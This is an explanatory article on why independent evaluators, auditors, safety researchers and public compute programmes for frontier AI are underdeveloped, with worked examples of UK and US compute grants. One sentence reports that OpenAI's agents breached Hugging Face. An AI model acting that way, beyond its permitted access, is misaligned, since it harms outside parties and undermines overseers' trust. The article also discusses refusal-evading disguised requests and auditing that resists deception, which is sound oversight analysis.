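# Missing intermediary institutions in frontier AI: compute access, model evaluation, safety research and auditing

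## What intermediaries do in an innovation system

Intermediary institutions in frontier artificial intelligence (AI) are organisations that stand between the companies that build the most capable AI models and the outsiders who want to test, study or check those models. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available, and its *developer* is the company that trains it and controls access to it. An outsider who wants to know whether such a model is dangerous needs several things she rarely has. She needs *compute*, the computing power used to train, run or study AI models, which is often measured in hours of work by a graphics processor (GPU-hours) or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). She also needs access to the model, often more than an ordinary customer gets, and an income while she works. If she finds something, other people need a reason to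 believe her, and somebody has to be in a position to act. In older industries, test laboratories, research councils, accreditation bodies and audit firms meet needs like these. Such institutions are missing from frontier AI in the sense that, although some organisations do similar work, few have an assured mandate, guaranteed access or funding independent of the companies they examine.

The concept of an intermediary comes from innovation studies, the field that examines how new technologies arise and spread. Since the 1980s, researchers in this field have used the term *innovation system* for the organisations, rules and relations through which people develop, spread and use a technology. The term reflects the view that firms rarely innovate alone and depend on universities, suppliers, customers and public bodies, and on the links among them. An *intermediary* is an organisation that connects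 others in the system by supplying something they need from each other, such as access, testing, funding or certification. Applying the concept to the oversight of frontier AI is an interpretation, because researchers developed it for other purposes, and it fits badly in places.

### The functions

Most later work starts from Jeremy Howells's *Intermediation and the role of intermediaries in innovation* (2006), which reviewed the earlier literature, built a typology of functions from it and tried this out on British cases. Howells defined an intermediary as an organisation that acts as agent or broker "in any aspect of the innovation process between two or more parties". It may tell one party about possible collaborators, broker a transaction, mediate between organisations that already work together, or help to find advice, funding and support. Howells's functions include scanning and processing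 information, adapting knowledge, gatekeeping and brokering, testing and validating technologies and standards, and commercialisation, according to Arnaldi and Neresini's *The role of intermediary organizations in the mainstreaming of Responsible Research and Innovation*.

Some of these functions have clear counterparts in frontier AI, though commercialisation has no obvious place in oversight. Testing and validation corresponds to an outside body running trials on a model and reporting what it can do. An organisation can act as a broker by negotiating with a developer so that university researchers can study a closed model, or by collecting computing time from those who have it and sharing it out.

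Accreditors assess the validators that check products against a standard, and declare which of them are competent to do so. In AI, accreditation appears in proposals for *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or recognise to verify AI systems or developers against set outcomes.

Arbitration fits Howells's definition less easily, because the mediator in that definition helps organisations that already collaborate. A researcher who has found a flaw in a model is not collaborating with a developer who believes she broke its terms of use to find it. A mediator who cannot bind either of them leaves the stronger party's advantage intact. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. It settles part of such a dispute in advance, but someone must still decide whether the researcher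 followed the rules.

An intermediary function is distinct from the organisations that perform it. Kivimaa, Boon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards a Typology of Intermediaries in Transitions* that many organisations intermediate as a sideline to consultancy, research, policy making or advocacy. The organisations in a field overlap, compete and depend on one another, and may still leave some functions unfilled. The number of organisations that test AI models is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone accredits the testers or settles disputes over access.

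### Serving two parties and serving a field

*Knowledge Intermediaries and Innovation Systems* (Malaver Rodríguez and Vargas Pérez, 2024) observes that Howells was mainly interested in intermediaries that support particular firms in particular projects, although he noted that the idea could apply to whole systems. *Roles of Systemic Intermediaries in Transition Processes* (Van Lente, Hekkert and colleagues, 2003) had already drawn this distinction. Traditional intermediaries, in its account, work mostly bilaterally. For example, a consultant might help a manufacturer adopt a new technique. *Systemic* intermediaries work across a network or a whole field, where they help to articulate needs and options, align the relevant actors, and support learning. The paper examines one such body, the Californian Fuel Cell Partnership, and judges efforts of this kind to be useful and necessary but not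 sufficient.

In AI, a firm that tests one developer's model under contract and reports to that developer serves at most two parties. A body would serve the whole field if it maintained common tests, compared results across developers and recorded why earlier tests had misled people. Such bodies have been slow to form, partly because their work would benefit many parties but, unlike contract testing, has no obvious buyer. The fuel cell case also suggests that bringing actors together may not be enough, since they may agree on what they need but still lack the means or motive to provide it.

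Kivimaa and colleagues reviewed 44 articles on intermediaries in *sustainability transitions*, the decades-long shifts of energy, transport and similar systems towards less damaging forms. They distinguished five types of intermediary by origin, position and neutrality. In that literature, a *niche* is a small space in which people try out radical novelties, and a *regime* is the established set of technologies, practices and institutions.

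| Type | Usual origin | Position | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Founders create it in order to intermediate | Inside or outside the regime | Seeks the standing of an unbiased broker |
| Regime | An existing organisation takes on the role | Inside the regime | An established player with a mandate or goal of change |
| Niche | Emerges as the niche develops | Inside the niche | Advances its own niche |
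| Process | Founders create it in order to intermediate | Outside both | Has no agenda of its own beyond facilitation |
| User | Emerges from among users | Inside the niche or the regime | Leans towards users' interests |

An organisation can belong to more than one type, and AI organisations are unlikely to fit any of them neatly. A government institute tasked with testing models looks like a systemic intermediary. A non-profit that grew out of a community worried about AI risk looks more like a niche intermediary, and its critics may see its founding beliefs as a bias. A consultancy that adds AI audits to its services is an existing organisation taking on a new role, and it has other business interests to protect.

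The typology is probably more useful for the doubt it raises about neutrality. Kivimaa and colleagues concluded that intermediaries in transitions are likely to have some bias, which may depend on politics, finance and technological orientation, although researchers often describe intermediaries as neutral. Niche intermediaries can also become part of the regime once their technology is dominant, and may then resist further change. *Positioning of systemic intermediaries in sustainability transitions* (2020), a study of three such bodies in agriculture, energy and healthcare, found that their standing is precarious because it rests on the promise of a field. Judging whether an AI assessor is impartial therefore requires examining what it depends on now, as well as whether it was impartial when it was founded.

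### The actors, and three kinds of work

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models and run their own tests on them. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of a state. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, an American research organisation, do similar work outside government, and commercial auditors and security firms sell testing and assurance. A *third-party assessor* is any outside body that evaluates or audits a developer or its models. An *embedded evaluator* is a third-party assessor that works inside the developer with access to internal systems, documents or staff. Foundations, governments and the developers themselves fund research, and academic researchers carry out much of it, often with little compute of their own.

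These actors do evaluation, audit and safety research, three kinds of work that people easily confuse. Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. The evaluator might write several hundred requests for help with such a break-in, some direct and some disguised, and count how often the model gives usable instructions. She might then ask the developer to switch off the safeguards to test whether the model has the skill at all. The first test requires only *black-box access*, which means access to the model's inputs and outputs. *White-box access* also includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its internal activity as it runs. In either case, her results apply only to the version of the model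 and the prompts she tested.

An *audit* is a third party's check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices against a standard, using non-public evidence. The auditor may well repeat the evaluator's test, but will also check whether customers use the same version that the developer tested, whether staff have loosened the safeguards for large clients, and what attempts the company has logged since release. The auditor will compare the internal results with the *system card*, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The auditor then gives an opinion on the claim, and the confidence it deserves depends on how deeply the auditor could investigate. The proposed *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) would grade that depth, from a time-limited check to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

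Safety research is the search for knowledge or methods that make models safer. The researcher asks why the disguised requests succeed. She might look for the internal activity that accompanies a refusal, find that disguising a request suppresses it, and train a variant of the model on which the disguise no longer works. Other developers can use the method if it is sound, and a failure may still be worth publishing. She might not need the model in the announcement, since a smaller one with public weights could be enough.

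The evaluator therefore needs access to the model, the auditor needs access to both the model and the company, and the researcher needs compute and time. An intermediary that supplies one of these may be no help with the others.

### When an intermediary counts as settled

Organisations that do each kind of work already exist, so a claim that institutions are missing requires some criterion. The one in use here is this reference's own working test and does not come from the innovation literature. An intermediary is *settled* if it has

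1. a defined mandate,
2. assured access to what it must examine,
3. funding that does not depend on its findings,
4. recognised standards to work by, and
5. someone with an obligation to respond to what it reports.

Financial audit in the United States is a mature example. Federal securities law requires listed companies to file yearly accounts audited by an independent accountant. Officers who mislead the auditor break the law. An auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence can decline to give an opinion, and the securities regulator does not accept accounts without one. A board that Congress created in 2002 oversees the standards and inspects audit firms. Auditors must report any likely illegal act they find within the company, and serious cases go to the regulator if the directors fail to deal with them.

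Financial audit is weakest on funding. The company under audit pays the fee, and a committee of its own board picks the firm. The fee is not allowed to depend on the auditor's opinion, but a dissatisfied client can look for another auditor the next year. Financial audit meets four of the conditions well and the third only in part, yet few people would deny that it is a settled institution, so the test is best read as a matter of degree. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee good work. Enron, for example, had audited accounts when it collapsed in 2001.

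An evaluator can also have access without being assured of it, as when a developer invites it to examine one model but is free not to invite it for the next.

### Where the frame fits and where it does not

One objection to applying the literature on innovation intermediaries to AI auditors is that it covers bodies that help innovation along, while an auditor may slow it down. *The different roles of innovation intermediaries to generate value* (Noviaristanti, Acur and Mendibil, 2023), a review of 257 articles, states that research in the field rests on the idea of the intermediary as a catalyst. It identifies four roles, which are knowledge broker, knowledge transfer enabler, orchestrator and value generator, and none of them involves slowing innovation. Kivimaa and colleagues mention intermediaries that obstruct disruptive innovations, but leave defenders of the status quo out of their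 typology. They also mention intermediaries that try to weaken an established regime, but these do so to make room for something newer, and an AI auditor has no rival technology to promote. The distinction between niche and regime is also hard to apply to the largest AI developers, because they are both the source of the new technology and the established powers in their field.

Audits often help innovation, because customers adopt what they have reason to trust, and this is presumably why validation appears among Howells's functions. But an auditor who correctly finds a model unsafe, and so keeps customers away from it, has also done the job well. Audits therefore cannot be judged by whether they increase adoption, the measure of success that this literature takes for granted.

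Much of the rest can stay, because the division into functions and the attention to gaps, origins and sources of bias do not depend on whether the result is more innovation or less. Some intermediaries have also had a public purpose. *Matching demand and supply in the Dutch agricultural knowledge infrastructure* describes a service that the Dutch government funded for an environmental aim. The service gave farmers vouchers for advice on reducing nutrient emissions, set up quality control and made the market for such advice more transparent.

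The assumption that both sides want the intermediary there does not carry over to auditing. A broker between willing parties needs no powers, but an auditor must be able to see and report things that a developer might prefer to keep to itself. Three of the five conditions above (mandate, assured access and the duty to respond) are there for that reason, and they draw more on audit practice than on innovation studies. Governance research comes closer to the auditor's position. *Intermediation in policy and politics* (Eitan, Levi-Faur and Tosun, 2025) treats intermediaries as actors that bridge the public and private sectors and help to resolve conflicting interests.

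Arnaldi and Neresini read the innovation literature more hopefully. They drew on a 2017 workshop in Padova, where twelve participants discussed how Italian firms might take on responsible innovation, which means attending to the wider social and environmental effects of their products. The participants thought that small firms lacked the money and expertise and tended to see responsible innovation as a cost. They suggested that certification agencies, research centres and technology transfer bodies could help. Arnaldi and Neresini interpret this help as intermediation, which no participant mentioned. The evidence is a few people's opinions, and it concerns nearly the reverse of the situation in frontier AI, where the firms have the resources and outsiders lack them.

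An earlier study of intermediaries in AI is less encouraging. Claire Holland, Adam McCarthy, Priscila Ferri and Philip Shapira studied intermediaries in AI-enabled engineering biology, which combines AI with the design of biological systems, and asked how far they weigh social and environmental goals alongside economic ones. Guidelines for responsible innovation recommend balancing these goals, but the intermediaries leaned towards traditional scale-up and commercialisation, according to the University of Manchester's *New Research Explores Role of Innovation Intermediaries in Shaping the Future* (2023). This is a single case study, and organisations that help bring products to market are not evaluators of frontier models. Still, it is evidence against assuming that an organisation will look after the public's interest simply because it is an intermediary.

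## Why these intermediaries have not formed on their own

Many people would benefit from trustworthy outside checks on frontier models, including the public, businesses that use the models and, often, the developers themselves. Such demand usually attracts suppliers, but six obstacles help explain why so few established intermediaries have formed here. Although the obstacles make one another worse, this section discusses them separately because money alone would remove only some of them.

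### Shared tests and findings as public goods

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its provider cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. Published safety tests and research findings both come close. For example, once someone announces that disguising requests in a certain way gets them past a model's refusals, every developer can check its own model for the same weakness.

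Suppose that five developers would each gain $2 million from a test suite that costs $6 million to build. A developer that builds it alone loses $4 million, so none does, although the five together would come out $4 million ahead. If they split the cost evenly, each would pay $1.2 million and come out $0.8 million ahead. But a developer that stays out while the other four pay $1.5 million each keeps the full $2 million, so each of the five has a reason to stay out. If two stay out, the remaining three pay $2 million each and gain nothing overall. Counting the benefit to those who are not developers, such as a hospital that uses the models, would strengthen the case for building the suite.

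Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument in general terms. A *benchmark* is a standard set of test items with a method for scoring the answers. Let *B* be its validity, meaning how well its scores distinguish between models, *V(B)* the value of that validity to society, and *C(I)* the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. The best investment for society maximises *V(B)* − *C(I)*. A private producer who captures only a share α of the value maximises α*V(B)* − *C(I)* instead, and so invests less. In the example above, α is one fifth for each developer. The shortfall follows directly from the assumption that α is less than 1, so the model explains why it would occur but not how large it is.

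Five companies can negotiate more easily than five hundred, and companies do sometimes cooperate. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released a shared safety benchmark in 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) lists reducing duplicated effort as one reason for making the benchmark open. But a model trained on public test items can repeat the correct answers and still be unsafe. Keeping the items hidden avoids this problem but gives outsiders less reason to trust the results. MLCommons expected that later versions would probably not be fully open.

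People who publish tests may also know little about the demand for them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks in *Between Rigor and Reality*, and the developers often did not know whether anyone was using their work. Those in industry based their own decisions on internal tests, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but developers who do not know who uses their tests will find it hard to charge for them.

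### The disclosure paradox

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) identifies a problem in selling information that also affects a market for outside assessment. Buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. Arrow suggested that buyers might use a rough guide, such as the average value of similar information in the past.

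An assessor who asks a developer for access is in the seller's position because she cannot show what she would find until she has access. The developer has to judge her by what earlier assessors found, so it undervalues an unusually good assessor and has little basis for judging a new method. The developer has a similar problem when it wants to convince outsiders that its model is safe. The best proof may be in its training code, weights and misuse logs, which it cannot show to everyone who doubts it without revealing secrets that rivals and attackers want.

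Arrow's argument does not fit this case exactly, because it assumes a buyer who wants the information. A developer may prefer that nobody find a flaw that would delay a release, so it may turn away an assessor even when it can estimate what the assessment is worth.

Arrow noted that the paradox disappears if the seller can retain property rights in the use of the information. In AI, confidentiality agreements give developers some of this control. Secure testing facilities could give them more by letting an assessor examine a model without being able to copy it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that such infrastructure can support deeper outside scrutiny, and describes the loss of security as limited. It also reports a gap between the facilities that are possible and those in use. Since technical means exist for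 at least part of the problem, the failure to use them needs another explanation.

### Control of access, and the small number of developers

These intermediaries have not formed on their own partly because AI companies decide who may assess them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessment was voluntary in December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, and they typically worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to reassess them.

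OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it agreed to let four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its internal models. But in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI did agree to let Apollo Research explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

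It is hard to build an organisation on access that a developer can withdraw. An evaluator who does not know whether she will have access to next year's models cannot promise a funder results on them or hire specialists to study them. Even if the developer never abuses its discretion, an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason not to offend it. People who depend on industry infrastructure are under implicit pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls *structural capture*, a term it takes from the researcher Meredith Whittaker.

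The small number of developers makes this dependence worse. An assessor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income when one leaves, compared with 1 per cent for an assessor with a hundred. If it had been spending 80 per cent of its income, it now makes a loss unless it cuts costs. An evaluator funded by donations loses access instead, because a single developer that excludes it hides a large part of the frontier from it. A new firm also has few potential first clients with whom to build a record. Dependence on clients makes auditors less willing to give bad news, a familiar problem in financial audit even for firms with many clients.

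Arrow's analysis of risk supports the same conclusion. Nobody can predict the results of research, and full insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. He thought the best protection within private enterprise was a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue. That describes a frontier developer much better than an evaluator with a handful of engagements.

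### Ageing methods and scarce people

Tests of frontier models go out of date, which makes it hard to write standards around them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a benchmark score is

*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*,

where *q* is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from leaked test items, for example) and ε is random noise. The noise in the score has variance σ²/*B*², where σ² is the variance of ε, so if validity falls by half, the variance quadruples. Validity falls because a test item distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading ones. An item that every model can solve no longer distinguishes between them, and neither does one that all of them fail. As models improve, then, a fixed benchmark wears out, and somebody has to write harder items at rising cost. In the example of the five developers, the bill for 6 would keep coming back.

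AI progress can outpace the process of setting standards. Esposito and Zhang recount that models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, in about eighteen months. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication. There is also no agreed way to withdraw an outdated benchmark. Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no equivalent of the version numbers and end-of-support warnings that software libraries carry, and researchers keep citing benchmarks after the conditions that made them valid have changed.

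A standard does not have to list test items. Financial auditing standards tell an auditor how to gather and weigh evidence, and such rules go out of date slowly. Esposito and Zhang recommend a similar standard for AI, with public procedures and a protected pool of test items that its maintainers continually renew. The fact that methods go out of date therefore better explains why AI has no fixed test than why it has no standard at all.

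People who can write new tests are scarce. Esposito and Zhang find that expert judgement earns a premium when it is hard to codify, but their data on more than a thousand professionals come from micro1, a commercial platform with an interest in that conclusion. British sources also report skills shortages, though in AI assurance generally, which means checking AI systems and vouching for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* names skills among the market's main challenges, alongside quality, access to information and innovation. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon lists the competencies that providers are looking for, from machine learning to law, ethics and data governance. Imperial College London found skills gaps and a lack of long-term funding in assurance for defence and security.

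Developers recruit from the same pool of people as evaluators, and can offer high salaries, company shares and daily work with the newest models. The size of the pay gap is uncertain because systematic comparisons are hard to find. An evaluator that spends two years training someone loses that investment when a developer hires her. Her move may well improve the developer's own testing, since people who move between firms spread knowledge, as Arrow observed, but it gives the evaluator less reason to train a successor.

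### Placing the causes in a scheme

Innovation scholars have a scheme for sorting obstacles like these. Anna Wieczorek and Marko Hekkert, in *Systemic Instruments for Systemic Innovation Problems* (2012), divided the problems of an innovation system into four kinds:

- *Actor* problems arise when relevant organisations are absent or lack the necessary skills.
- *Institutional* problems concern rules that are missing, too weak or too strict. "Institutions" here means laws, standards, norms and habits, not organisations.
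- *Interaction* problems arise when ties between actors are missing, too weak, or so strong that one party depends too heavily on another.
- *Infrastructure* problems concern physical facilities, knowledge or finance that is missing or inadequate.

Assigning the six causes below to rows required interpretation, because the scheme predates frontier AI and several causes could fit in more than one row.

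| Cause | Main kind of problem | What is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and findings are public goods | Infrastructure | A common stock of tests, and finance to maintain it |
| The disclosure paradox | Interaction | A way to deal before either side can see what the other has |
| Developers control access | Institutional | A rule that gives outsiders a right to look |
| There are few developers | Interaction | Assessors depend too heavily on each one |
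| Methods age quickly | Institutional | Standards that can survive a change of tests |
| Skilled people are scarce | Actor | Assessors with enough expertise |

The scheme separates causes that need different remedies, but it does not rank them or trace how one contributes to another. A grant can pay for a test suite or staff training, but it cannot give anyone the right to examine a developer's systems. Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish a *capacity gap*, a shortage of resources, from a *control gap*, in which people contribute to evaluations without authority over priorities, methods or publication. In the African projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure behind it had at most partial independence.

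### Negotiating a legitimate role

Even an intermediary with staff, money and access needs other organisations to accept its role. *Positioning of systemic intermediaries in sustainability transitions*, by Van Lente, Boon and Klerkx, describes a role as a negotiated set of rights and obligations. An organisation claims a position through its statements and actions, and others accept, alter or reject the claim. The claim also needs a *storyline*, a shared account of the situation that makes the position seem reasonable. In AI, an assessor who publishes a warning about a model claims a right to address the public. A developer that calls the same work a "collaboration" offers the assessor a different position, and Mother Jones criticised OpenAI and its assessors for using the term.

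The Dutch cases in the study show how such claims fail. Around 2000, Novem, an energy agency with over 400 staff, put itself forward as manager of the national shift to sustainable energy. It never got the role, because some organisations saw it as a competitor to commercial advisers and others thought it was really a policymaker. A committee on drugs for rare diseases gained influence by taking a firm position on how hospitals should pay for them, but the health ministry that had created it then questioned its neutrality, and critics thought it was becoming activist. Both bodies had a ministry's backing, so official sponsorship does not guarantee that others will accept an organisation as an intermediary.

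According to Van Lente, Boon and Klerkx, systemic intermediaries face several dilemmas of legitimacy. They need enough expertise to earn a place but must not overrule their partners, and they have to avoid both steering too much and contributing too little. They also depend on the structures they are supposed to disrupt. Van Lente and colleagues speculate that such bodies go through a cycle in which they are welcomed, grow more assertive, and meet resistance, often from their own funder, until they have to find a new role. Their evidence comes from three publicly initiated Dutch bodies, which cannot establish a general pattern. But the same tension is easy to recognise in AI, where an assessor needs the goodwill of companies it must be prepared to embarrass.

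### Assurance that others do not recognise

Fathom's *The Missing Layer* argues that serious assurance work already exists, but that organisations do not share it, cannot easily combine it and do not recognise one another's results. Fathom bases this on conversations with people in healthcare, finance, property and AI assurance.

Suppose a hospital pays for a careful check of an AI tool that summarises patient records. If its insurer, its regulator and a neighbouring hospital all accept the report, one check serves four organisations. Otherwise each has to pay for its own or go without. Fathom calls the result a "three-sided market failure". Businesses that use AI cannot show they are trustworthy in a form others accept, assurance firms cannot grow because demand is irregular and unstandardised, and insurers lack the data to price the risk. Buyers also have no standard way to vet evaluators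 and no common definition of independence to hold them to.

Fathom has a stake in this diagnosis because it advocates IVOs, which would supply the recognition it finds missing. Three of the four people it quotes by name speak mainly for AI users and investors, not for assessors of frontier models. Burges Salmon, writing from a different position, offers some support by noting that the UK Accreditation Service has not accredited existing certifications for AI assurance. Fathom's account of duplicated effort is plausible, but it does not show that IVOs are the best answer, because accreditation, insurers' rules or an agreement among large buyers could also bring about mutual recognition.

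### Whether the field is merely young

A rival explanation is that the field is new and intermediaries will form in time without intervention. The introduction to van Lente, Boon and Klerkx's study gives this some general support. It describes new technologies as ill-defined at first, with standards, regulations and roles becoming more specific over time. Auditing and product testing also offer precedents. Many listed American companies had their accounts audited before federal law required it in the 1930s, and fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body, in the 1890s. The insurers had a direct motive because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. If insurers cannot yet price AI risk, as Fathom argues, that motive is weaker in AI.

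Recent evidence is ambiguous about whether the market would produce these intermediaries unaided. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British trade body techUK, describes a maturing assurance sector that is already ahead of its American and German counterparts relative to the size of the economy. But the UK government has committed to a consortium to work towards an assurance profession, a skills framework and an innovation fund, so further growth in Britain will not show what the market does unaided. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors can also be read as either voluntary or a response to pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them as something no one was forcing the company to do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* stresses the pressure on OpenAI after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company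 that hosts AI models, and reports that OpenAI itself linked the assessments to its commitments under an accord with the White House.

Time should ease the shortage of skilled people and improve assessors' procedures, but it will not by itself change who controls the models, how many developers there are, or who benefits from a test that someone else paid for. If the main problem is that the field is young, developers should come to offer similar terms of access and renew them routinely, and insurers and buyers should start to accept the same reports, without new legal duties. If these structural causes matter more, the number of assessors may keep rising while access remains at developers' discretion, widening after a scandal and narrowing when attention moves on. Because the number of assurance firms could grow in either case, counting new ones cannot show which explanation matters more.

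Tracking what happens to assessors after they publish unwelcome findings would be more informative. Two METR employees helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI signed a further agreement with METR after the investigators published their findings. This slightly supports the young-field view, but it is one case, and OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time. Comparing places that require access with places that do not would also help, although a developer that has to open its systems in one country may find it simpler to offer the same terms everywhere.

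## How researchers outside the companies get computing power

Governments may struggle to get outsiders access to closed models, but they can buy computing power, and several have. Programmes that spend government funds to give particular groups access to computing power are usually called *public compute*. Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and found in *Computing Commons* that most of these programmes serve researchers. Safety researchers can apply like anyone else, but few of the programmes are intended mainly for them.

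### From application to result

Suppose the researcher who wants to know why disguised requests get past a model's refusals works at a British university and has chosen a model with public weights. She could apply to use the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK government's pool of AI supercomputers. The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the University of Cambridge hosts Zenith, which replaced an older machine, Dawn, in October 2026. The easiest way to get access is the Gateway route. UKRI, the public body that funds British research, gives the rules for this route in its guide *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

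The project lead needs a contract with an eligible organisation that outlasts the project, so a researcher without an institution cannot lead one. The lead fills in a form and uploads answers to the assessment questions. One member of the delivery team gives the answers a light review for novelty in the use of AI, useful outputs and support for the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. The team sorts applications into three tiers and awards computing hours every two weeks. Top-tier applications come first, with newcomers ahead of previous users. If hours run short, the team uses a partial lottery. Middle-tier applications may also get hours by lottery.

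A successful applicant can expect access about a month after applying. She gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no money. She cannot postpone the start, but she can request 50 per cent more hours once she has used 90 per cent of her allocation. A non-profit evaluator outside academia must also fund part of any applied project itself. The free computing can make up at most 70 per cent of a small organisation's project costs, and less for experimental development.

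Larger awards involve more scrutiny. In the summer of 2026 the government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, in awards of between 50,000 and 1.4 million for six or twelve months. Each applicant reviewed up to five of the other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline forfeited their own application. Reviewers also looked for previous GPU use, so the small route is a practical first step towards a larger award.

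The American counterpart is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funding agency, launched as a pilot in January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower process with longer awards. An applicant based at an eligible American organisation sends a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A committee that includes every supplier of computing then matches the chosen proposals to machines, sometimes granting less computing than requested. The applicant hears within three months, waits another one to three weeks for set-up, and has up to a year to do the work. She must make the results openly available, which could be a problem for research that might reveal a new way around a model's safeguards. She can start sooner by asking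 for a small trial allocation, which reviewers decide on within two weeks.

### What 10,000 GPU-hours can do

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. A grant of 10,000 H100-hours then supplies

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

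Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The grant provides roughly 1/1,400 of that. The GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so the same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much computation the British awards provide.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
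|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 1/1,400 |
| Largest award in the open access call | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1/10 |
| The whole open access call | 8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| Every chip in Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 times |

The American pool is no larger. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts NAIRR's total at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 5,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of that peak, the entire resource would need five months to repeat the training of GPT-4. Nagar and Eaves think this capacity is probably too small for the country's researchers.

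Safety research often needs far less than that. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Adapting a model of 70 billion parameters with 100 million tokens of new text takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the Gateway grant would be enough for some 340 such runs if nothing went wrong. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, but usually uses the chip less efficiently. Even at 10 per cent of the chip's peak speed, the grant is enough for nearly 13 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model. The researcher could record the model's internal activity while it refuses requests, train variants that resist the disguise and test each one thoroughly. She could also train a model of about 11 billion parameters from scratch, on 220 billion tokens, if she wanted to control everything it learned from.

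She could not train anything close to a frontier model, or find out whether her method still works after the long and expensive training that developers give frontier models. If a behaviour appears only in the largest models, she may not see it at all. A positive result on a smaller model is still useful, but somebody with more computing power has to check that it holds for larger ones.

### Public machines, vouchers and donations

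Governments can own the machines, pay for time on commercial ones, or persuade companies to donate capacity. The choice affects who can withdraw the computing power, which matters most to researchers whose findings might embarrass a supplier.

Public ownership lets the state decide who uses a machine. Davies and Vipra judge that public facilities built for AI support AI research effectively, including safety research. The European Union's version is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking established in 2018 that shares supercomputers across member countries. Nagar and Eaves give its budget as about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Academics and public bodies can apply for free time, as can companies that agree to publish their results. The newer AI Factories programme combines computing with support for start-ups and industry. The plan was for 15 sites by 2026 and nine new supercomputers, enough to triple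 EuroHPC's AI capacity. Access to public machines can still be interrupted, as the British government reserves the right to pause projects on AIRR if urgent national work needs the machines.

A voucher lets the user buy time from a commercial cloud provider. The government does not have to build anything, and the user is not limited to chips the state bought years ago. In July 2026 the British *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 of cloud credits each, with a ballot if too many applied. At an illustrative price of £3 per GPU-hour, the maximum would buy 133,000 hours, or thirteen times a Gateway award. Universities could not apply, and applications were open for one week. India includes vouchers in its IndiaAI Mission, along with an online marketplace where researchers, students and entrepreneurs can find cloud computing. In August 2025,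 Nagar and Eaves described this programme as still at an early stage.

NAIRR combines public computers with donations. Its federally supported computers had about 1,360 H100-generation chips in January 2026, and many older ones. Over 25 private-sector and non-profit partners contribute cloud time, software or credits for using their models. Voltage Park, a cloud company, reports in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* that it pledged a million H100-hours. That would be enough for a hundred awards the size of a Gateway grant.

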